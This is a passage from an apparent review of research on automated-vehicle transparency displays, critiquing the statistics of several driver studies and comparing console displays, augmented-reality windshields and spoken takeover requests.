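Li and colleagues analysed trust with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all N ratings from lowest to highest and compares the groups' average ranks. The ranks 1 to N average (N + 1) ÷ 2, so one rating from each of 36 people would give 18.5. The three published trust ranks average 36.5, the figure for 72 ratings. Li and colleagues appear to have entered the ratings from each person's two drives as if they came from two different people. The task ranks average 72.5, which fits 144 scores, or four per person.

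Statisticians call this pseudoreplication, which Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, defines as treating observations as independent when they are not. According to *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments*, the real sample size is the number of smallest units that can each receive a treatment independently. In the Tongji experiment those units are people, because each person used the same display for both drives, so the sample size was 12 per group, not 24.

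A person in the SAT 1 group who is wary by nature might give a low trust rating after both drives. The second rating adds little information about the display, but the test counts it as an independent rating from another person. The test therefore underestimates how much group averages vary by chance, which makes a gap between groups look more surprising than it is.

The size of the error depends on how strongly records from the same person correlate. If each person contributes m records with a correlation of ρ, the chance variation in a group's average is roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what the test assumes. Dividing the published statistic by that factor gives a rough correction. In the worst case, where each person's records are all identical, the factor is m.

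| Measure | Records in the test | People | Published statistic | Worst case | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 72 | 36 | 26.1 | about 13 | 6.0 |
| Digit task score | 144 | 36 | 8.5 | about 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Gaze at console | 136 | 34 | 5.8 | about 1.5 | about 3.3 |

The trust result remains significant even in the worst case (p ≈ .002), but the other two may not. The task result loses significance if a person's four scores correlate at more than about 0.14, and the gaze result if they correlate at more than about 0.25. Correlations that large are likely, because some people are consistently better at a simple task and some consistently watch the road more. So the evidence that the fuller displays changed behaviour, and not just trust ratings, is weak.

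The same mistake probably hid an effect of urgency. Each person drove at both settings, so the natural test compares each person's two ratings, which removes stable differences between people. Treating the ratings as coming from separate people leaves those differences in as noise. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* draws a similar distinction for experiments on mice, where false positives become more likely when a mouse gets the same treatment repeatedly, but not when it gets each treatment once. Average trust was 4.96 out of 7 in the low-urgency drives and 4.57 in the high-urgency ones. Based on the published standard deviations, a paired test would have found this difference significant if people's two ratings correlated at more than about 0.56. A correlation that high is quite possible, so the experiment is poor evidence that urgency made no difference to trust.

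### A car that never fails

Li and colleagues conclude that showing the car's action and projection "may result in increased trust calibration". Their experiment can't support this, because the car was ready to handle the truck safely in every drive. It made no mistakes for people to accept or correct, so they could only use the automation properly or underuse it. People might have trusted the car just as much if the display had shown an animation of a smooth lane change regardless of what the car had detected.

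The paper describes the eight takeovers as "clearly an undesirable result of mistrust". That is fair because the car was about to steer around the truck. In the crash that inspired the scenario, however, the driver needed to take over, and a display that drew the driver's eyes from the road would have made that less likely. Looking away from the road is harmless for a passenger at SAE Level 4 but unsafe for a driver supervising the car at SAE Level 2.

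Researchers who study uncrewed vehicles often measure how accurately people use the automation, and *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites many such studies. Some driving researchers have done something similar by making the simulated car fail.

### Is SAT 1+3 enough?

The case for SAT 1+3 is that it should work as well as the full display in urgent situations and take less effort. Average workload was encouraging, lowest with SAT 1+3 and highest with the full display. The differences were not significant, but with so few people and such varied ratings, that does not show that the displays take equal effort. A rough 95% interval for the SAT 1+3 average minus the SAT 1 average runs from −34 to +22 points if all the drives are independent, and from −46 to +35 if each person's two ratings are identical. Both intervals extend above 16.5 points, the difference between the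 full display's average and SAT 1's, so adding projections alone could take more effort than adding both projections and reasons appeared to.

The evidence that the full display is too demanding is no better. The display's higher average score was not significant either, and the published p-value of .074 was probably also calculated from 72 drives. Calculated with one rating per person, it could be as high as about .27. Li and colleagues also report a group mean of 100.64, which is impossible for the weighted average on a 100-point scale that they describe.

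SAT 1+3 and SAT 1+2+3 may have received similar trust ratings because the event was so easy to understand that the two screens looked much alike. Several participants in these groups said they had not noticed what information the display gave and had based their decision on the road. One looked at the road first and found it was too late by the time he turned to the animation. Another called the full display a little messy and preferred to look outside. The stopped truck was in plain view and needed little explanation, but reasons might matter more when the car brakes for something the driver can't see.

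If SAT 1+3 is particularly useful under time pressure, its advantage should grow as time gets shorter, which would be an interaction between display and urgency. For trust and workload, Li and colleagues tested display and urgency separately, which cannot detect an interaction. They did test for one in the gaze data and found none. After the animation, the SAT 1+3 group in the low-urgency drive had the highest task scores and looked at the console most, whereas the hypothesis predicts a larger advantage under high urgency.

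The urgent drive may not have felt urgent, since some participants said the two drives were hardly different. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of takeover timing, points out that whether a time budget is long enough depends on how much time the driver needs. Six seconds can be tight for someone who has to put down a phone, understand the scene and steer, but these participants did not have to do anything.

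There was also no SAT 1+2 group. Participants who saw projections trusted the car more than those who saw only its current action, but adding only the reasons for that action might have raised trust just as much.

### Two related experiments from 2022 and 2023

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers did add the levels in order. *Effects of Automation Transparency on Trust* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) compared SAT 1, SAT 1+2 and SAT 1+2+3 displays for fully autonomous driving in several road scenarios. The 2024 paper lists it among the studies in which trust or performance rose with the level of transparency, and reports that displaying the car's reasons increased trust. It also cites this experiment and one by another team for the finding that trust became better calibrated over time.

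The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible if projections provide most of the display's benefit. The full display would then beat one without projections, and removing the reasons would make little difference. But the results would look the same if any extra information raised trust up to some limit. A single experiment with SAT 1, SAT 1+2, SAT 1+3 and SAT 1+2+3 groups could distinguish between these explanations.

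Another team at Tongji University, with no authors in common, studied a driver who does have to pay attention. You, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Research on Transparency Design Based on Shared Situation Awareness in Semi-Automatic Driving*, put 16 people in a simulated SAE Level 2 car travelling at about 30 km/h in the middle of three lanes. A faster car came up from behind on the left, straddling the lane line, and passed. Participants tried three versions of a display modelled on Tesla's:

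- Design 1 coloured the overtaking car red for as long as it was in view.
- Design 2 changed the colour from red to yellow to grey as the car moved away.
- Design 3 added a yellow patch to announce the car before it came into view.

You et al. worked from Endsley's stages and Lyons's model of transparency rather than the SAT model. They described the red colour as comprehension, the changing colour as projection and the early notice as perception. The changing colour doesn't clearly count as projection under the SAT definitions, because it shows how dangerous the other car is now, not what it will do next. The early notice tells the driver more about the future, and participants scored highest on the projection questions with Design 3. None of these additions showed what the participant's own car was about to do.

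| Average score | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (out of 7) | 5.73 | 6.02 | 6.15 |
| Awareness (SAGAT, share correct) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 3.32 | 3.35 | 3.54 |

Twelve of the 16 participants preferred Design 3. Some said that the changing colour caught their attention, whereas they would have to keep watching a constant colour. Ratings of helpfulness differed significantly between the designs (p = .017), with Design 3 ahead of Design 1. Awareness did not improve, which matters more for a driver who is supposed to be supervising. You and colleagues conclude that workload rose with the amount of information, but the averages differ by at most 0.22, with standard deviations of about 1.3. The paper also describes its scales inconsistently. It gives the range of NASA-TLX as 0 to 100, and it defines 7 as the worst score on the usability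 questionnaire but treats higher scores as better.

The statistics again appear to treat repeated ratings as independent. The p-value for helpfulness was calculated as if 48 people had each rated one design, when 16 people had each rated three. Because each person tried every design, this error may well have made the helpfulness test too cautious. But it overstates the evidence for the correlation of 0.49 between helpfulness and scores on the projection questions, which You and colleagues use to argue that projection information improves usability. With 16 independent pairs, a correlation of that size would have a p-value of about .055. Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that projections made the display helpful, because people who followed the scene more easily may have liked the display more for that reason.

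### Work since 2025

These three experiments all predate 2025, and no later study appears to have repeated the comparison of SAT 1, SAT 1+3 and SAT 1+2+3 in a car. The closest is *From Black Box to Transparency* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Nanjing University of Science and Technology led by a different Li. Its 29 participants each rode in a simulated car three times: once with no information about the system, once with a standard console display of speed and navigation, and once with an enhanced display that added the car's planned path on the windshield and views from its sensors.

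The team used tests designed for repeated measurements, which avoids the double counting. About 38% of participants braked at least once both with no display and with the standard one, compared with 28% with the enhanced display, but the number of interventions did not differ significantly. The paper's results section gives the standard display an average usefulness rating of 4.3 out of 5 and the enhanced one 3.6, but its discussion says the enhanced display scored highest. Whichever is correct, the experiment could not separate the effects of the SAT levels, because the enhanced display added a path and sensor views together.

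The effect on takeovers is clearer in *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026), a study of automated driving in complex urban environments. Drivers switched off the automation less often when the car shared its assessment of the situation with them, and they responded no more slowly when they had to take over. The Tongji experiment had only eight takeovers, too few to establish either result.

Other researchers now use the SAT model as a template without testing its levels against one another. *Designing transparency for automated driving* uses it to convey the car's uncertainty through ambient light. *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* turns the levels into "What", "Why" and "How" messages and studies their form and timing. Its third message recommends a manoeuvre to the driver, whereas the original SAT 3 is a prediction of what will happen.

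## Augmented-reality windshields that show perception and plans

People in the Tongji experiment had to look away from the road to read the console. An augmented-reality overlay puts the same kind of information on the driver's view of the road. But it can cover things the driver needs to see, and a whole windshield has room for far too many graphics.

Pokam and colleagues (2019), in *Principles of transparency for autonomous vehicles*, studied how much of its processing a car should show the driver. They tested five interfaces with 45 participants. The interfaces showed some or all of four functions: information acquisition, information analysis, decision-making and action execution. The car drove itself for part of the journey, and the driver had to be able to take over properly afterwards.

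### From the car's functions to graphics on the road

The same team had described its design method in Pokam Meguia, Chauvin and Debernard (2015), *Augmented Reality Interface Design for Autonomous Driving*, and in Debernard, Chauvin and colleagues (2016), *Designing Human-Machine Interface for Autonomous Vehicles*. The team started from a manoeuvre, here a motorway lane change, and worked out what someone would need to know to carry it out. To do this, it used Cognitive Work Analysis, a framework for deriving information needs from the constraints of a job.

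The team used the first two phases of the framework. The first sets out the purpose of a lane change, the criteria for a good one (duration, risk and comfort), and the functions it requires, such as judging gaps. The second traces the decision on a chart called a decision ladder. When the car comes up behind a slow vehicle, the main steps are:

1. **Alert:** there is a slow vehicle ahead.
2. **Information:** where the surrounding vehicles are, how fast they are going, and whether they are indicating.
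3. **State:** whether the gaps are safe, and what the other drivers intend.
4. **Options:** change lane now, or stay behind.
5. **Procedure:** indicate, cross the line, and settle into the new lane.

From this, Pokam Meguia and colleagues listed what a driver should know about the surroundings and the automation. The items on the automation include its intentions, its current action, what it perceives, how it understands the road rules, and how long it can keep driving. A driver could not read all of this during a manoeuvre that takes about six seconds on average. The team therefore planned to sort the items into a matrix using the four functions, which come from earlier work on which parts of a task a machine can take over. Rules based on the matrix would determine what appeared first in each situation.

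The four functions are steps in the car's processing, so they do not match the SAT levels one to one. The examples below, from the 2015 lane-change analysis, illustrate the functions and do not show what the five interfaces displayed.

| Function | Example in a lane change | SAT level |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | The vehicles and lane markings the car has detected | SAT 1 |
| Information analysis | Whether the gap is safe, and what another driver intends | SAT 2 for the gap, SAT 3 for a predicted movement |
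| Decision-making | The choice to change lane or stay | SAT 1 for the choice, SAT 2 if the display gives grounds for it |
| Action execution | The car indicating and moving across | SAT 1, or SAT 3 if the display projects where the car will end up |

A planned path is as hard to classify here as it was in the earlier coding of display items for the truck scene.

### The necessary parts and the preferred whole

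No interface was best on every measure. Pokam and colleagues found that an interface with no transparency did not help people understand the environment, and that information acquisition and action execution seemed "quite necessary" for awareness. The size of any benefit is doubtful, because van de Merwe and colleagues list an experiment that is probably this one, in which people watched an automated car, among those where transparency had no effect on awareness.

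The team also measured discomfort but did not identify a most comfortable interface in its summary of the findings. Participants preferred the interface with a high level of transparency. Pokam and colleagues describe these as first results that need more analysis.

If acquisition and action are the necessary parts, drivers mainly need SAT 1 information. Explicit reasons may add little because drivers can often work them out, as they probably could with the stopped truck in the Tongji experiment.

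The study design can't establish this, though. Four functions that can each be on or off give 16 combinations, and the team tested five. Five interfaces are just enough to estimate each function's effect, and only if no function changes the value of another. That is unlikely here, since showing a detected truck and a planned swerve together explains more than showing either alone.

Two small experiments are broadly consistent with these findings. *AR4CAD* (Müller, Colley and colleagues, 2022) tested overlays in a simulator with 18 people. Trust depended heavily on showing the car's driving decisions and other road users, and less on showing information about the location. *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauss and colleagues, 2021) used virtual reality to compare four displays with no display. All four raised the 20 participants' trust, with hardly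 any significant differences between them, but an experiment this small could detect only large differences.

### An explanatory windshield in clear weather and fog

Much stronger evidence that an overlay can improve awareness comes from Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll (2018), in *Catch My Drift*. They designed a windshield for a fully automated car in a city, where even a reliable car sometimes has to brake hard for reasons its passenger hasn't noticed. Some elements stayed in fixed places on the windshield:

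- a bar that rose as the situation became less predictable for the car
- a panel with road signs and reasons, such as a potential hazard that made the car slow down
- signals for imminent braking or acceleration
- a panel that read YIELD or DRIVE, according to what the car planned at the next junction

Other elements were overlaid on the road scene. Outlines marked possible threats in yellow and direct threats in red. Red arrows on the road showed the direction of traffic approaching a junction, with up to three arrowheads to indicate its distance. A bar across the lane showed where the car would stop in an emergency, and rotating cubes hovered over vehicles behaving oddly. The display therefore contained all three SAT levels, and the experiment switched nearly all of it on or off at once.

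Thirty-two people each took four automated drives of about three minutes, with the display on and off, in clear weather and in fog that cut visibility to about 50 metres. With the display off, they still had basic trip, speed and navigation information. The routes included children crossing from behind cover, cars running red lights, and debris on the road. At set moments the screens went black and participants answered questions about the scene, as in SAGAT.

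| Average | Clear, off | Clear, on | Effect (*g*) | Fog, off | Fog, on | Effect (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness test (share correct) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 1.13 |
| Self-rated awareness (1 to 19) | 10.69 | 13.75 | 0.59 | 8.28 | 13.38 | 1.49 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.62 | 5.53 | 0.66 | 4.12 | 5.38 | 0.95 |
| Stress (1 to 7) | 4.16 | 3.22 | 0.51 | 4.59 | 3.19 | 0.64 |

Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. By the usual convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. All the differences in the table are statistically significant. The tests had 10 to 12 points each, so people with the display scored about two points higher in clear weather and three points higher in fog. People with the display in fog scored higher on average than people without it in clear weather.

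Lindemann and colleagues also predicted that the display would limit how much fog reduced situation awareness. Average scores fell by 0.05 in fog with the display and 0.10 without it, but the difference was not significant (p = .416). However, participants' ratings of their own awareness fell significantly less with the display on.

The gains in test scores are large, but part of them may come from participants reading the answers off the windshield. One sample question asks from which directions cars are entering a junction, which the red arrows show. Another asks what the car will do next, which the YIELD or DRIVE panel often shows. This information is useful, but correct answers to these questions don't show that participants saw more of the road itself. Lindemann and colleagues also gave credit for each real threat a participant identified and deducted nothing for false ones, so a display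 that made people see threats that weren't there would not have lowered their scores.

The simulated graphics were also better than any real car could display. They appeared at the same depth as the objects they marked, so participants did not have to refocus between a nearby image and a distant pedestrian. They covered the whole windshield, whereas a Volkswagen head-up display available in 2020 had a virtual screen of 217 by 88 millimetres.

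### Detection, prediction and planning compared

The experiment that best separates the types of graphic gave much less favourable results. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, filmed a drive through the busy centre of Ulm, in Germany, and added three kinds of overlay:

- **Scene detection** coloured pedestrians and cyclists red, vehicles blue and signposts yellow.
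- **Scene prediction** put a circle above each person to show whether they were likely to cross, and drew arrows for the expected paths of other vehicles.
- **Manoeuvre planning** drew similar arrows for the car's own path.

The video had eight versions, one for each combination of overlays turned on or off. The 216 participants, all from the United States, each watched one version online and imagined being in the car.

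The three overlays resemble the SAT levels but follow the order in which a car's software works. Detection corresponds to SAT 1, predictions about other road users to SAT 3, and the car's planned path mainly to SAT 1 again, even though it comes last in the software. None of the overlays shows the car's reasons, so SAT 2 is missing unless viewers infer it from the others.

| Average rating | Overlay | Without it | With it | p |
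|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | Car's path | 3.54 | 3.11 | .001 |
| Mental workload (1 to 20) | Predictions | 9.89 | 12.40 | .001 |
| Too many visualisations (1 to 7) | Predictions | 2.53 | 4.16 | < .001 |
| Car recognises all pedestrians (1 to 7) | Predictions | 5.65 | 4.51 | < .001 |

Colley and colleagues measured overall awareness with the SART questionnaire and found no difference between the eight versions, but the questionnaire could easily miss a real improvement. On its separate scales, people reported that the situation demanded more of them when they saw predictions, and that they understood the situation better when they saw detections.

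Some of the smaller effects are probably chance. An experiment with three on-off factors tests seven effects for each measure (three single effects, three pairs and one three-way combination). If none of the factors had an effect and the tests were independent, at least one of the seven would still be significant about 30% of the time. The effects in the table remain significant after correcting for this, but two more interesting results do not. People found the reasons for the car's behaviour clearer (p = .023) and rated their understanding higher (p = .046) when the display showed detections with the planned path than when it showed the path alone. This would make sense if drivers infer the reason from the two together, but the result needs to be replicated.

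Colley and colleagues report no significant harm from displaying more information and recommend combining all three overlays. Their own trust and workload figures contradict the claim of no significant harm. The confusion may come from using two kinds of test. Comparing the eight versions in pairs, with about 27 people in each and a strict correction for 28 comparisons, showed no significant differences in trust or workload. A more powerful test, comparing everyone who saw a given overlay with everyone who did not, showed effects on both.

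They also suggest that people who saw no overlays overtrusted the car, and that the overlays corrected this. That is reasonable for the pedestrian predictions, which came from a real neural network and were sometimes wrong. It does not explain the drop in trust, which occurred when the display showed the car's planned path. The team had added that path by hand in video-editing software, so it could not have revealed the limits of a real planner. Some ratings also changed for reasons unrelated to driving ability. Participants who saw predictions rated the car's steering slightly worse (5.64 against 5.99 out of 7), although every version showed the same drive.

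The colours may have made the predictions harder to read. Blue marked a vehicle in the detection overlay, a pedestrian's intention in the circles, and high certainty in the arrows. Yellow marked both signposts and pedestrians whose intention was unclear. A simpler design might have worked better, so the experiment is weak evidence against showing predictions in general.

Differences between the studies may explain why trust rose in Lindemann's simulator and fell in Colley's video. Lindemann and colleagues marked only objects that mattered to the car's decisions, and their markings were always right, whereas Colley and colleagues marked nearly everyone in a crowded street. In Lindemann's study, in Munich, an examiner also explained each element of the new windshield before participants rode with and without it, so they could easily guess which version the team hoped they would like. Colley's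 online viewers saw only one version.

### Highlights, single paths and anchored graphics

More recent work examines how to draw detections and predictions rather than whether to show them. Tran, Peillard and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, ran three online studies with prerecorded videos. In the first, they compared five ways of highlighting an object (a box, a spotlight, an arrow, a zoomed view and full colouring) against no highlight in five driving scenes. The best highlight depended on the scene. Boxes and spotlights worked better when something partly hid the object or the scene was ambiguous.

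In the second study, which concerned predictions, showing a single predicted path increased trust and perceived safety the most, while people found a display of several possible destinations less clear and less helpful. This is a problem for SAT 3, which is supposed to include uncertainty. If a cyclist ahead might turn left or go straight on, a single arrow is easy to read but leaves out one of the two possibilities, and people may trust the car more because they don't see that the prediction is uncertain.

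In the third study, Tran and colleagues displayed the time to contact with an object either at a fixed place on the screen or attached to the object. Attaching it made objects easier to detect and improved trust and perceived safety. When the number is at a fixed place, the viewer must work out which object it refers to. On a real windshield, the advantage of attaching it depends on accurate alignment, because a countdown that drifts from a cyclist to the car behind would be worse than one at a fixed place.

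### What overlays hide

The simplest drawback of an overlay is that it covers part of the road. A solid marker that looks half a metre wide at 20 metres blocks a strip 1.25 metres wide at 50 metres, enough to hide a person standing there. Outlines cover less than filled shapes, which is one argument for boxes over full colouring. Lindemann and colleagues kept the fixed panels away from the centre of the view and temporarily hid some elements when a threat was imminent. Even so, 22% of their participants said the graphics blocked their view, and half said the display distracted them or kept them from observing the surroundings for themselves.

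An overlay's bright outlines can also draw attention away from objects it doesn't mark, so a driver looking at three marked cars may overlook an unmarked cyclist. Lindemann and colleagues knew of this problem, called attentional tunnelling, but considered it less important for a passive passenger. It matters far more for a driver supervising at SAE Level 2.

Reducing clutter can make it harder for drivers to tell what the car has missed. If the car marks every road user it detects, an attentive driver who sees an unmarked cyclist can infer that the car has probably not detected them, and act on that. If it marks only the relevant ones, the car may instead have detected the cyclist and judged them harmless. Colley and colleagues chose to mark everything partly for this reason, and their display was also the more cluttered one. But most of the clutter came from the predictions. The four versions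 with predictions averaged between 3.75 and 4.63 on the "too many visualisations" question, and none of the others averaged above 2.79, so marking every detected object may be acceptable if the display leaves out most predictions.

People's opinions are a poor guide to whether a display strikes the right balance. In Lindemann's experiment, 81% of participants said they would prefer the explanatory windshield in a real car, including some who found it distracting. Awareness scores rose with the display on, but participants' overall ratings of their own awareness did not correlate significantly with their test results. In clear weather, those who felt they perceived the most tended to score slightly lower. A rich display can make people feel informed by showing how much information the car has, whether or not they notice what it leaves out.

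A better test would leave some hazards unmarked and count how many drivers notice them with the overlay on and with it off. None of the experiments above did this. A 2026 head-up display experiment involving missed hazards comes closer, and is covered in the section on displays that expose a failure without an alarm.

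## Explaining actions and takeover requests

A car can also explain its actions in text or speech. These block less of the road than an overlay, but they take time to read or hear. When the car brakes for no visible reason or hands back control, a message can describe what is happening (SAT 1), give the reason (SAT 2) or predict what will follow (SAT 3), though there may be time for only one of these.

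### When the car acts and the driver watches

Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, graded explanations by Endsley's three stages. They had 340 licensed drivers in the United States watch six short videos online, in which an automated car did something odd but defensible, such as stopping well short of a green light to let an emergency vehicle pass. In one video the car stops abruptly, and a few seconds later a pedestrian crosses the street. The messages for this scene built on one another:

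| Explanation | Text it adds | Closest SAT level |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | "Running pedestrian detected" | SAT 1 |
| Comprehension | "Pedestrian has an intention to cross the street" | SAT 2 |
| Projection | "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian" | SAT 3, although Chen and colleagues list risk under SAT 2 |

Six groups each got one of the three explanations, either as text alone or as text with a synthesised voice. A seventh group got no explanation.

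Partway through each video, participants answered three multiple-choice questions about the scene. All three explanations raised their scores, with no significant difference between them. As with Lindemann's windshield, some of the gain may have come from participants reading the answers off the display. In the practice video, one correct answer was that the pedestrian intended to cross the street.

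Trust was highest with the comprehension text, and significantly higher than with no explanation, perception alone or all three lines. However, the type of explanation accounted for only about 3% of the variation in trust. Workload was also highest with the comprehension text, and significantly higher than with perception alone or no explanation. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that these participants were working harder to interpret the scene. Reading time can't be the main cause, because people who saw all three lines had more to read but did not report significantly more workload than people with no explanation.

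Avetisyan and colleagues think the third line lowered trust because it was redundant, but its wording could also explain the drop. They meant the line to describe what would have happened if the car had not stopped, though a viewer could read it as a forecast that the car was about to hit someone. The Tongji console display projected the car getting safely past the truck, and people who saw it trusted the car more. The result may therefore be evidence against warnings about what might have happened, rather than against projections in general.

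Participants were also less satisfied with the three-line explanation than with the shorter ones when it appeared as text alone, but adding the voice made it more satisfying. They had no non-driving task and never needed to intervene. Because the car handled every scene, the experiment did not test calibration. The next section covers experiments with spoken agents that vary the car's reliability.

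Leaving out the reason for an action can do harm when the driver is able to take back control. Avetisyan and colleagues summarise a 2015 experiment by Jeamin Koo and co-workers, in which the car took control from the driver and braked to avoid an obstacle. Drivers were told beforehand what the car was doing, why (for example, "obstacle ahead"), or both. They drove most safely when told both, but their workload was also highest. When told only what the car was doing, they drove worse because they tried to take back control without understanding why it had braked.

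### Status updates, instructions and hazard locations

A message can skip the explanation and tell the driver what to do. Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019), in *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, tested this with 30 drivers in a fixed-base simulator. The car drove itself on a road with a 70 mph limit while participants searched for the letter Q among Os on a touchscreen. It could not steer around stopped vehicles. Each drive had four of these, two or three of them in the car's own lane, and the driver had to take over for those or the car would make an emergency stop. Every participant did three drives of about 10 minutes:

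- **No message.**
- **Status:** "Stopped vehicle ahead", 5 seconds before reaching the vehicle.
- **Status and instruction:** the same words at 6.5 seconds, then "Take control now" or "No action needed" at 5 seconds.

Petersen and colleagues classify the car as SAE Level 3, but in the drive without messages, people had to spot the stopped vehicles themselves, as Level 2 drivers must. They also describe the instruction as projection, although it contains no prediction.

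| Average | No message | Status | Status and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score | 27.8 | 30.6 | 31.3 |
| Share of time looking at the road | 18% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Takeover, after the stopped vehicle appeared | 9.1 s | 8.0 s | 9.9 s |
| Distance to the vehicle at the lane change | 97 m | 130 m | 85 m |

Both messages raised trust and reduced glances at the road, and adding the instruction did not significantly increase either effect. The messages did not by themselves improve performance on the letter search. People who trusted the car more completed more searches in the drives with instructions, but trust made little difference in the other drives. "No action needed" may explain this, since drivers who trust the car can take it as permission to keep searching.

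The later takeovers that Petersen and colleagues treat as a sign of trust probably happened because drivers who expected an instruction waited for it. The 5-second message came about 9 seconds after the stopped vehicle appeared. With the status message alone, drivers took over about a second before that point on average. With the instruction, they took over about a second after "Take control now". Waiting also left them little safety margin. Drivers lost points if they came within 76 metres of a stopped vehicle before changing lanes, and at 70 mph the average distance of 85 metres was only about 0.3 seconds from that limit.

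Two later experiments compared showing drivers where to go with showing them where the danger was. Huang and Pitts (2022), in *Takeover requests for automated driving*, gave 24 students beeps, lights and vibrations on one side. In some drives the signal marked the lane to move into, and in others it marked the lane to avoid. Drivers took over slightly sooner when it marked the lane to move into, but the difference was marginally significant.

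Martinez and Huang (2024), in *From young to old*, tested more informative graphics with 21 younger and older drivers. The display either marked surrounding vehicles with coloured squares or pointed to the safest lane with a green arrow. Martinez and Huang expected the arrow to do better, but drivers processed information faster and were more aware of the scene with the squares. An arrow lets a driver act without finding the hazard, which is fine as long as the arrow is right. If the car has missed a motorcycle in the "safe" lane, a driver who has been looking at the traffic is more likely to notice it.

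### The reason for a takeover request, and its consequence

At SAE Level 3, the driver may have to take over after several minutes of not looking at the road. A 2024 simulator experiment compared four takeover requests on a centre-console screen, and each of the 20 participants tried all four. The car, travelling at 50 km/h, stopped detecting the lane lines 100 to 150 metres before an intersection, roughly 7 to 11 seconds away. One request showed only an instruction to take over. The others added the reason for the system's error, the error's outcome, or both.

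| | Request only | Reason | Outcome | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful takeovers | 20% | 35% | 70% | 90% |
| Self-rated awareness (SART), compared with request only | – | +3.75 | +5.05 | +5.65 |

The outcome may have helped more than the reason because the reason concerned the car's own equipment. A driver who learns that a sensor has failed still has to work out what the car can no longer do. "Stopped vehicle ahead" is also a reason, but it concerns the road and gives the driver something to look for. Both reasons are SAT 2 information, so the SAT level alone doesn't show how useful a reason will be.

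However, the experiment used an unusual measure of success, counting a takeover as successful if the driver turned in the direction of the navigation route, which was on the console screen with the explanation. People who spent longer reading a fuller message may simply have been more likely to notice the route. The experiment did not measure takeover time or steering quality, so it can't show whether the extra reading delayed anyone.

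Xie and Yuan (2024) measured reaction time in *The Impact of Autonomous Driving Takeover Assistance Information Design*. They sorted takeover information into three levels based on Endsley's stages and the SAT model, and put it on the instrument cluster. Their 20 drivers met roadworks on a motorway with less than 6 seconds to a collision, and a voice told them to take over immediately. The simplest display showed the state of the system, the traffic and the navigation. The next added an explanation of the car's behaviour and an analysis of the hazard ahead, and the fullest also recommended an action.

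| | Simplest display | With explanation | With explanation and recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful takeovers | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Reaction time | 5.0 s | 4.5 s | 4.2 s |
| Braking rate | 30% | 15% | 5% |

On these figures, drivers reacted sooner when they had more to read, and the number who succeeded rose from 12 to 18. But Xie and Yuan give no significance tests. Each driver took over with all three displays "in turn", and the paper does not mention varying the order. If everyone started with the simplest display, practice could produce the same pattern. Xie and Yuan also paused the simulation during the takeover to ask drivers about their awareness, which gave them time to think that they would not have on a road.

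Drivers with more than five years' experience gained little from the recommendation, and 10% of them did not want to follow it. Less experienced drivers benefited more. This result resembles that of the second RoboLeader experiment, in which explanations were little help to people who could already see the hazards.

The clearest reported time saving comes from Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Transparency and Message Framing on Drivers' Subjective Perceptions and Behaviors*. Thirty-one drivers, averaging about 23 years old, approached a crash scene in a simulator. The message came at 103 metres, for an intended time budget of 7 seconds. Some messages began with the reason ("An accident ahead") and others left it out. Each then described either a gain ("slowing down = fewer collisions") or a loss ("not slowing down = more collisions").

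Drivers took about 2.5 seconds to take over when the message gave no reason, and 0.88 seconds less when it did. They rated messages with a reason about half a point better on a seven-point scale. The loss wording did not make drivers significantly faster. It irritated them more, by half a point out of five, and they found it less persuasive and less sensible overall. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well drivers steered.

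The 0.88-second delay may be unrelated to the missing reason. When the message gave no reason, the experimenter pressed the brake to imitate a car slowing down by itself, and a driver whose car is already braking has less need to hurry. Participants also had no non-driving task and could presumably see the crash scene whether or not the message mentioned it.

### A spoken reason in a six-second budget

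Listening to an explanation takes up some of the time it is meant to save. In *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation*, Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the lengths of three spoken messages they recorded in Japanese. "Take over!" takes 2 seconds to say twice, and "Thick fog, take over!" takes 4 seconds to say twice. A sentence explaining that the car has trouble recognising lanes and vehicles when visibility is under 40 metres takes 10 seconds.

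Suppose a driver will reach a hazard in 6 seconds and needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel. That response time is about the average in Zhang's experiment when the takeover request included no reason, but someone watching a film would probably take longer. The time left for steering or braking depends on whether the driver listens to the whole message before moving.

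| Message | Length | Time left if the driver listens first | Time left if the driver moves at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 2 s | 1.5 s | 3.5 s |
| Fog and request | 4 s | None (0.5 s too late) | 3.5 s |
| Full explanation | 10 s | None (the message outlasts the budget by 4 s) | 3.5 s, with the voice talking throughout |

At 80 km/h, 1.5 seconds is 33 metres and 3.5 seconds is 78 metres.

The table leaves out any benefit from hearing the reason, but hearing about the fog could save the driver some time looking around for the problem. For a driver who listens to the end, the word "fog" and its repetition add 2 seconds, so the explanation is worthwhile only if it saves more than 2 of the original 2.5 seconds. A driver who waits through half of the extra speech needs to save more than 1 second. For a driver who moves at the first sound, any saving is a gain, as long as the voice doesn't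 distract.

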